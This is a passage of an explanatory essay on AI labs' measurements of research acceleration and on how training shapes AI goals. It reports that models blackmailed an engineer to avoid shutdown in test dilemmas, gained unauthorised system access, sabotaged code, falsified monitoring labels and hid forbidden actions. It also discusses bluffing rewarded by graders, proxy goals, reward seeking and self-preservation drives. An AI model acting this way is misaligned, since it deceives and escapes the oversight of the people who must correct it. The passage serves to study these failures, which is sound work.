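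Surveys suggest smaller gains. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated, at the median, that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools had made them three times faster at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gave tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

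### Speed on a fixed task and judgement on an open one

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks that model to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

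The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Comparing models is more informative because they all get the same task, and the comparison shows a very large improvement within a year. But people fixed both the goal and the test in advance, so this is the bounded kind of self-refinement that Chen and colleagues found in nearly all the papers they surveyed.

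Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the human made the better choice. It favored the choice of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

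Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the human had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Claude has better research judgement than the company's staff. In another 127 cases, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one set of cases or the other, researchers would have to choose badly in more than about 68% of their decisions for Mythos Preview to win more than half of all comparisons. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, because both models faced the same moments. A model could also help a researcher who is stuck, even if it usually loses to a good researcher.

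### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

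About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 80%, which is the share of lines Claude wrote, including those written under a person's direction. If people direct nearly every change and AI writes nearly every line, both figures will be high.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since provided a measure closer to Google DeepMind's. In September 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, although it wrote most of the company's code. Leading a task means that Claude could complete most of it from a high-level instruction, under human supervision, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains.

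In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed by AI's contribution. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is the loosest sense of the term. AI could do much of this work without speeding up progress, for example if ideas were getting harder to find and AI only kept progress from slowing. The lab's situation may also have changed since October, but the October report is better evidence about speed than a remark in an interview, because it draws on a measured trend.

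### An outside estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

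The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

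Part of the acceleration is visible only in internal models. Their recent scores make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI's help would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

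Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) had already described the effort to build self-improving AI as secretive. The redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

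The private evidence sometimes differs from what Anthropic has emphasised in public. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

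### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another kind of evidence in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and later teach it to act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss.

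Pachocki reported the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a line with one bend to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

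The new rate is based on less than a year of models, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives other reasons for caution. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The company also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful.

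A larger problem is that the loss leaves out what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in one stage of training therefore does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster, and broader capability indexes show no matching break for OpenAI. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability, that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer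 outputs.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Outside estimates of the computing power used to train them had usually been too high.

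Kaplan's account makes a software loop more plausible. If progress had come mainly from bigger training runs, adding AI systems as researchers could have helped little until someone bought more chips. AI systems can help find better algorithms. But Kaplan does not say whether people or AI systems found the recent ones, and he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

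### Whether AI caused the faster progress

Progress sped up as AI took on more of the work, but something else could have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation of OpenAI's record. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have caught up over the next five or six months by using the greater computing power it now had. On this account, the acceleration came mostly from human research that took a long time to produce results. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to account for the record better.

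The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, also found a general acceleration around that time. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests this may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

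METR accepts part of this. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has stayed at roughly twice the old rate throughout, both judgements can be right only if the other causes faded while AI's contribution grew to replace them. That could have happened, since a new training method often brings easy gains at first, and Claude improved a great deal over the same months. The evidence that would settle the matter may be in the material Anthropic redacted.

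AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company's capability index rose no faster. AI coding doesn't guarantee faster progress. It may help only when models can also run experiments and choose between results, or when the company has enough computing power to test what they produce.

The cause of the acceleration may matter less than it seems to whether a loop could sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if AI caused the acceleration, a modest rise in capability adds more research labour than he had thought. If it did not, the same research effort produces more progress than he had thought. Either finding strengthens one link of the loop. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of pace rules out the strictest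 views of how much scarce computing power limits progress, but a shortage of experiments could still slow the loop later.

### A directed process that improves itself

AI development in 2026 is therefore deliberate design with a growing amount of self-improvement within it. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is well under way, because each generation of models helps people build the next. No company has reported it in the stricter sense, where AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. *Could AI ever build itself?*, a Live Science article about a September 2026 paper by Chinese researchers, describes a scale for such systems from Level 1 to Level 5. People largely lead development at the lower levels, and AI takes over more of it at each level. Anthropic's figures fall somewhere between the two ends, since Claude led about a quarter of the company's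 model research in September under human supervision.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that it says can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

Some people at these companies expect the human part to shrink quickly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Clark knows the company from inside, but Axios notes that Anthropic's warnings also support its image as the responsible developer.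 Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude already does. It may be harder, because much of it is choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, where Claude is weakest.

People could also lose influence before they hand over any decisions. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company also uses Claude to check changes. In a test on past claude.ai incidents, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before they reached users, which makes it useful alongside human review but a poor replacement for it. If the volume of code keeps growing, reviewers will have to either slow development or accept more changes they have not examined closely.

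People could still direct even the system that Clark predicts, in which someone tells an AI to make a better version of itself and it does so with no further help. That person could specify what "better" means, test the new model and refuse to use it. If they didn't specify what "better" means, the AI would have to decide that itself, including what its successor should aim at.

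## How designers' intentions become, or fail to become, a system's goals

Developers have no way to put an intention directly into a modern AI model. They write the intention down, turn the writing into grades, and use training to turn the grades into changed weights. The weights then produce behaviour in situations that the developers may never have considered. The goal can change at every step, so even if people keep control of AI development, a system may not want what its designers wanted. Bostrom relied on a link between designers' intentions and a system's goals when he proposed predicting those goals from the designers' competence.

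In *AI Goals Forecast*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) examined these steps for an imagined future system that can do the work of AI research engineers. One of his examples, honesty, is a useful goal to trace through each step.

### From an intention to a grade

The designers of an AI system may not all want the same thing. A company's developers might agree that they want an honest assistant but disagree about whether it should tell a white lie about a user's poem. Kokotajlo notes that such a project has hundreds of employees, some of whom may have intentions they would rather not publish.

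The developers' written specification includes the rule "Always be honest." This leaves open whether the assistant may lie to prevent imminent harm, or say something true in a way that misleads. A longer document would answer some of these questions. But Kokotajlo points out that most legal codes are longer than any specification, and judges still disagree in good faith about how to apply them to new cases. A capable model could probably work out what the developers meant by an unclear rule, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt their intention as its own goal, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants without trying to provide it.

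Human raters or other AI models then grade the assistant's answers, and they can reward honesty only when they can detect it. Suppose the assistant doesn't know the answer to a question. Admitting this scores 0.5, because it is honest but not very helpful. A confident guess scores 1, unless the grader notices that it is wrong, in which case it scores 0. If 40% of guesses are right and the grader catches every wrong one, guessing scores 0.4 on average, so admitting ignorance is the better strategy. If the grader catches only half of the wrong guesses, guessing averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and training strengthens bluffing even though the specification hasn't changed. Admitting ignorance scores higher only if the grader catches more than five in six wrong guesses.

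Following some parts of a specification also lowers a model's other scores more than following others. Kokotajlo compares two rules meant to keep a model harmless. The first, never threatening to kill users, does not lower the model's other scores. The second, considering whether a task is part of an unethical scheme and refusing if it is, may lower its helpfulness score. Training could therefore reinforce the first rule and weaken the second. Similarly, an assistant might become reliably truthful about dates and prices, which are easy to check, but much less truthful when it summarises its own work.

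This pressure can also change how a model interprets a rule it still follows. Kokotajlo imagines a system that should act in humanity's best interests but spends most of its training on research for its parent company. If it concludes that humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, it loses time it could have spent on its tasks, and its developers may treat the conclusion as a bug. A model that believes the company's work is good for humanity avoids both problems, so training favours that belief.

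### From grades to behaviour

Even error-free grading does not determine which goal a network learns. Suppose one assistant values honesty, another tells people whatever a careful grader would accept, and a third is honest only when someone could check. A grader that never makes a mistake would give all three full marks, so training would favor one only if its goal were easier for the network to learn.

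The three assistants could behave very differently after training. Suppose each works alone for a week and then reports on an experiment that nobody will repeat. If the experiment failed, the assistant that values honesty reports the failure. The one that is honest only when someone could check may invent a success. The one that aims to satisfy graders might do either, depending on whether it still acts as though a grader were reading.

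Human direction helps here because developers can revise earlier steps. If they find in testing that the assistant invents results, they can reword the rule, hire better graders and train it again. But they can only correct the faults they find, and an assistant that is honest only when someone could check will look honest in most tests.

A goal that a programmer writes into a program works differently. A simple route planner adds up the minutes for each possible route and picks the smallest total, and anyone who reads the code can see this. The programmer may have chosen a poor measure, such as one that sends lorries past a school, but the planner will keep minimising that measure rather than something that resembled it during testing. Similarly, a bank's software gives customers their true balance because a programmer wrote it to read the balance from a database.

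Nobody knows how to write such a line for honesty in general. Developers use training because they can recognise many honest answers without being able to define honesty. They can still choose a poor measure, as the route planner's programmer did, and training also adds the risk that the network learns something other than what they measured. Writing "be honest" in a model's instructions does not remove this risk, because the model's training determines how it responds to the instruction.

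### Grown rather than crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this difference central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Mind Matters (2025), which is critical of the book, summarizes its core argument as saying that modern AI is grown, not crafted, that people who grow something lose control over what it becomes, and that the resulting minds will develop and pursue their own desires, most likely killing everyone as collateral damage. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

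"Grown" means that engineers write the training program and choose its data, but the program sets the billions of weights. Engineers can read the value of every weight without knowing what most of them contribute to the model's behaviour. If the argument is right, keeping AI systems out of the research would not solve the problem, because people could choose every training example and approve every version of a system without choosing its goals.

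Mind Matters replies that text generators cannot think. That doesn't matter if a system has a goal whenever it behaves as though it were pursuing one, as Good's homing missile does. A better reply is that AI systems are grown, but growing something doesn't mean losing control of it. Dog breeders have never designed a brain, yet they can predict with some confidence that a retriever will bring things back. AI developers can do more than breeders, since they can test the same model in a million situations, measure what happens inside it, and restore an earlier version if they dislike the latest one. A defender of the book could answer that breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and that no dog was clever enough to behave well only while the breeder was watching. This answer is stronger for a superintelligence than for today's models.

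Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book offers too little evidence for such a drastic conclusion, and Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain their premises. An argument about a technology that does not exist yet can be sound without experiments, but this one depends on how often training fails to produce the goals that designers intended, and experiments on existing models can at least begin to measure that.

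The record so far is mixed. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If he is right about current models, growing an AI can give fairly good results. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points to the many researchers working on aligning AI with human values, and argues that the weakest part of the book's case is the claim that a superhuman AI would be powerful enough to kill everyone. This last objection is about what a misaligned system could do, so it doesn't address the argument about goals.

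Yudkowsky and Soares are right that designers cannot ensure a system has the goals they intend simply by being in charge of it. The inference from "grown" to "out of control" is much weaker, because designers can have different degrees of control over a system that is grown.

### The maze and the cheese

A small experiment from the early 2020s, which Kokotajlo describes, is the standard example of a proxy goal. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right area. At least three goals would have earned the same score:

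- get the cheese, wherever it is
- go to the top-right area, and once there get the cheese
- get the cheese if it is in the top-right area, and otherwise avoid it

The researchers then put the cheese in other places. The network moved past it towards the top-right corner, so it had learned something like the second goal.

The researchers wanted the network to get the cheese and rewarded it for doing so, so the grading was not at fault. The proxy arose because the cheese was always in the top right during training, and "top right" was easier for the network to learn as a goal than "cheese". Researchers call such built-in leanings inductive biases, and they can rarely predict them. Kokotajlo considers such predictions "more an art than a science", if even that.

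In the maze, the researchers could have fixed the problem by moving the cheese around during training. Developers of a general assistant can vary its training too, but they have to guess which coincidences matter, and some are hard to remove. For example, every answer in graded training is graded, so an assistant that is honest only when graded behaves the same there as one that is always honest.

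The experiment shows that a network can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, but it is little evidence of how often this will happen. Pursuing the intended goal also leads to high scores, so a network might well learn that goal. Kokotajlo's larger example is human beings. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet most people care about friends, reputation, work and honesty, and few care about spreading their genes as such. These things accompanied reproductive success often enough to become goals in their own right. Wanting children and grandchildren, however, comes fairly close to what evolution selected for.

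Evidence from large models is newer and harder to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. The tests required the models to run without their usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the incidents reflected poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

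The second of these faults looks like a proxy goal. Finishing the task usually goes along with success in training, so a model could learn to value it above the limits its developers intended. The motivated reasoning resembles the convenient beliefs that Kokotajlo expected training to favour. Developers can't identify a large model's goal with one simple change, like moving the cheese. They would have to test the model in many situations to tell whether it valued finishing tasks for its own sake or had wrongly judged that the task justified the harm.

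In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. These four behaviors would be hard to explain with one proxy. A model that coaches a whistleblower, for example, may be acting on a value its developers gave it, but taking that value further than they wanted.

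### What safety training teaches

The best public evidence on whether intended values carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic. Its researchers first placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 did this and what training would fix it.

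The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, but concluded that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, with no tools for the model to use. Claude had learned to behave well in chats, but when it acted as an agent it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text. In support of this, further reinforcement learning made even an otherwise untreated model behave better, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the behaviour.

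The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept answers in which the model did not misbehave. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What the researchers trained on | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
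|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in such dilemmas, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same, with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour barely helped, but the examples worked much better when the answers explained the ethical reasons for the choice. To get such answers, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its values while it wrote, then removed that instruction before training on the answers.

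In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. This data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though it was much less similar to the tests. A model trained on the answers before they were rewritten still misbehaved 19% of the time. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered far more than the topic.

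The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests without a matching improvement in audits that used other situations. This is worse than not helping, because developers lose a warning sign while much of the problem remains. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

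Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of which were aimed at the tests. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose tasks that teach harmlessness for that stage. It is less clear whether the benefit would survive long training on tasks that reward getting results by any means, and the researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating. Another limitation is that most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

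Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder for developers to find out why a model acted as it did.

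A third group at Anthropic had better results on a narrower problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each fault, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

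These findings are compatible. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix and could measure their progress. Lindsey was describing attempts to give a model a character that stays consistent in every situation, including those without benchmarks. Developers can apparently make an assistant less deceptive in many kinds of conversation, but they can't yet infer from this that it will report honestly on a week of unsupervised work. A prediction about a superintelligence would depend on the same kind of extrapolation, over a far larger gap.

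### What models inherit from human writing

When safety training did not cover a situation, Claude relied on what it had learned from human writing. During pretraining, a language model learns how people and characters of many kinds behave. Kokotajlo describes a theory in which later training selects and fixes one of these characters, so that the assistant behaves as it does partly because such a character would.

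Many of the AIs in human writing are villains. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude may have treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does. When they changed the AI's name in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more under other names than it did as Claude, as if the safety training had applied only to the Claude character. It still often misbehaved as Claude.

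Kokotajlo cites another experiment, in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) made it more likely to cheat. What people write about AI can therefore influence how AI behaves, and developers can use this deliberately. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good mental health, for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many described only ordinary awkward exchanges with users. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers reasoned that a character with a healthy human psychology would behave well in other ways too, though they admit that any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

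This inheritance makes a trained model's values more predictable than goals chosen arbitrarily from all possible ones. It would be surprising if a language model cared only about counting grains of sand, since hardly any character in its training text does. In his 2025 essay, Hubinger compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after learning more and reflecting at length. He thought the choice between them would be close and that he would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's impression of one model, but it suggests that the inheritance can include a good deal of what people value.

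Training on human writing narrows the possibilities, but it does not settle which character a model will show in a given situation, because that writing contains saints, swindlers and fanatics. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a gap that remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned a great deal about the intended character without fully adopting it. A model could also reason its way out of its starting values, as some people do when they study philosophy and come to hold an ideology. The influence of the text may also fade as developers do more reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, and nobody knows how much of it would remain in a superintelligence.

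### Whether trained systems come to want reward

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning gives a system the goal of getting a high score. The forum version of Kokotajlo's forecast, *What goals will AIs have?*, tentatively lists the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike among those who take this idea most seriously.

One argument holds that enough training leaves a model with only the desire for reward. Suppose a model values honesty. It will eventually meet a training task in which a lie would score higher, and if it tells the truth, training will shift its weights slightly towards lying in such cases. The same happens to a model with any other goal that sometimes conflicts with the score. A model that always pursues the score has no such conflict, so if it also understands how it is graded, training has nothing left to correct.

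The critics argue that a reward is a number the training program uses to decide how to change the weights, and that the network need not represent that number, let alone pursue it. If the grading is good, honesty may rarely conflict with high scores, and a few conflicts among millions of tasks might not be enough to replace one goal with another before training ends. The network might also learn to pursue something in the tasks that closely tracks reward, instead of reward itself, as the maze network learned to pursue a corner.

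The critics' favourite comparison is with humans, whose brains also strengthen whatever led to certain internal signals, though few people care mainly about those signals. Kokotajlo thinks drug addicts and people who consciously put their own happiness above all else come closest to doing so. He is less sure about organisations, because many companies seem to pursue something like a score, such as their share price. The comparison with people is only moderately reassuring, because an AI that does AI research might know its own training program in detail, while most people never learn exactly how their brains produce rewards.

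The two sides sometimes mean different things by "wanting reward". A system might want the score itself, in which case it would rewrite the grading program if it could. Or it might try to do whatever would have scored well in training, even after training has ended. In ordinary use, a system of the second kind could be hard to tell from one that follows its specification. They would differ where the graders had been easy to fool. For example, if bluffing had fooled the graders, the second kind would bluff when it did not know an answer, while a system that follows its specification would admit that it did not know.

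Developers can test whether a model wants reward by offering it a large one for plainly violating its specification. High scores alone are poor evidence, because, as Kokotajlo notes, almost any goal could lead a capable model to perform well in training. If the model expects poor scores to change its goals, scoring well protects them, so the score may be only an instrumental goal. The model's behaviour after training, when reward no longer constrains it, is better evidence. That behaviour depends on how the network generalises from what it learned, and the result may be simpler than continuing to act as if it were being scored.

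A system may also combine several of these goals, either weighing them against each other in every decision or switching between them according to circumstances. Kokotajlo thinks switching is likely, and compares it to a company that talks about its mission but pursues profit whenever the mission leaves room for argument. An assistant like this would refuse to state an outright falsehood, because the specification clearly forbids it, but it would choose whichever true statement its graders liked best. Its developers would have succeeded only where the specification was clear, and a superintelligence would face many cases that nobody had thought to clarify.

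## Whether self-improvement makes a system pursue consistent goals

Training may leave a system with conflicting goals that it switches between as circumstances change. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that self-improvement would end this inconsistency. He expected a self-improving system to become an agent that behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolved program.

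### How waste could push a system towards consistency

Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose it starts in Palo Alto with $100, and each move costs $1, which it always thinks is worth paying. Three moves bring it back to Palo Alto with $97. After 33 loops it has $1 left, which it spends on going to San Francisco. It now has no money and still wants to be in Berkeley.

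Omohundro calls this a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. He was reworking a theorem from economics that originated with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The original proofs start from axioms that a rational agent should obey, but it is hard to argue that a messy AI system will obey any particular axioms, so Omohundro asked what the system would lose by breaking them.

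Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. Suppose an agent thinks each of the two horses in a race has a 60% chance of winning. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whichever horse wins. According to the theorem, an agent with no vulnerabilities of either kind must act as if it had a utility function and a consistent set of probabilities, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility.

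Self-improvement matters to the argument because a system that can change itself could look for vulnerabilities before they do it any harm. Evolution does not look ahead. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If shiny bumpers had been common while the species was evolving, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) makes the same point about markets, where competitors put pressure only on the mistakes they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would have a reason to remove every vulnerability it could find, including those nobody had exploited yet.

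In this respect, training is more like evolution. It corrects the mistakes that lower a network's score on the tasks developers give it, but may leave inconsistencies that those tasks never expose. If Omohundro is right, a superintelligence that had examined and rewritten itself would have more consistent goals than one that people had only trained.

Omohundro also expected a self-improving system to write its preferences down as an explicit utility function, which he thought would require few resources and rule out circular preferences. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he concludes that if designers do not choose a utility function at the start, the system will eventually choose one for itself.

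### The four drives and instrumental convergence

The argument is about the form of a goal system, and it leaves the content open. A consistent agent might want money, world peace or victories at chess. But Omohundro thought that its form would be enough to predict four "drives" in any agent that could achieve its goals better with more resources:

- **Efficiency:** the agent tries to do more with what it has. It might move memory from one part of its program to another until an extra gigabyte would be equally useful in either.
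- **Self-preservation:** a chess machine that cares about future wins will resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games.
- **Acquisition:** the agent seeks more matter, energy, space and time. With a long enough horizon, the chess machine might want a spaceship to reach the resources in space.
- **Creativity:** the agent looks for new ways to increase its utility.

These are tendencies, and an agent need not follow one that its goals explicitly oppose. For example, designers could give a system a goal with a built-in limit on resources, although Omohundro expected that it would still face pressure to acquire more.

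Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this claim. He expected most intelligent agents to seek self-preservation, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on the first half of Omohundro's argument, that self-improvement produces consistency. The phone company's assistant could have circular preferences about which customer to call first and still predict that it will settle no more problems once someone switches it off. An objection to the consistency claim therefore does not refute the claim that many agents would seek resources. Nor does an objection to the resource claim refute the consistency claim, since a perfectly consistent agent might have no use for more resources.

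### Preferences with gaps

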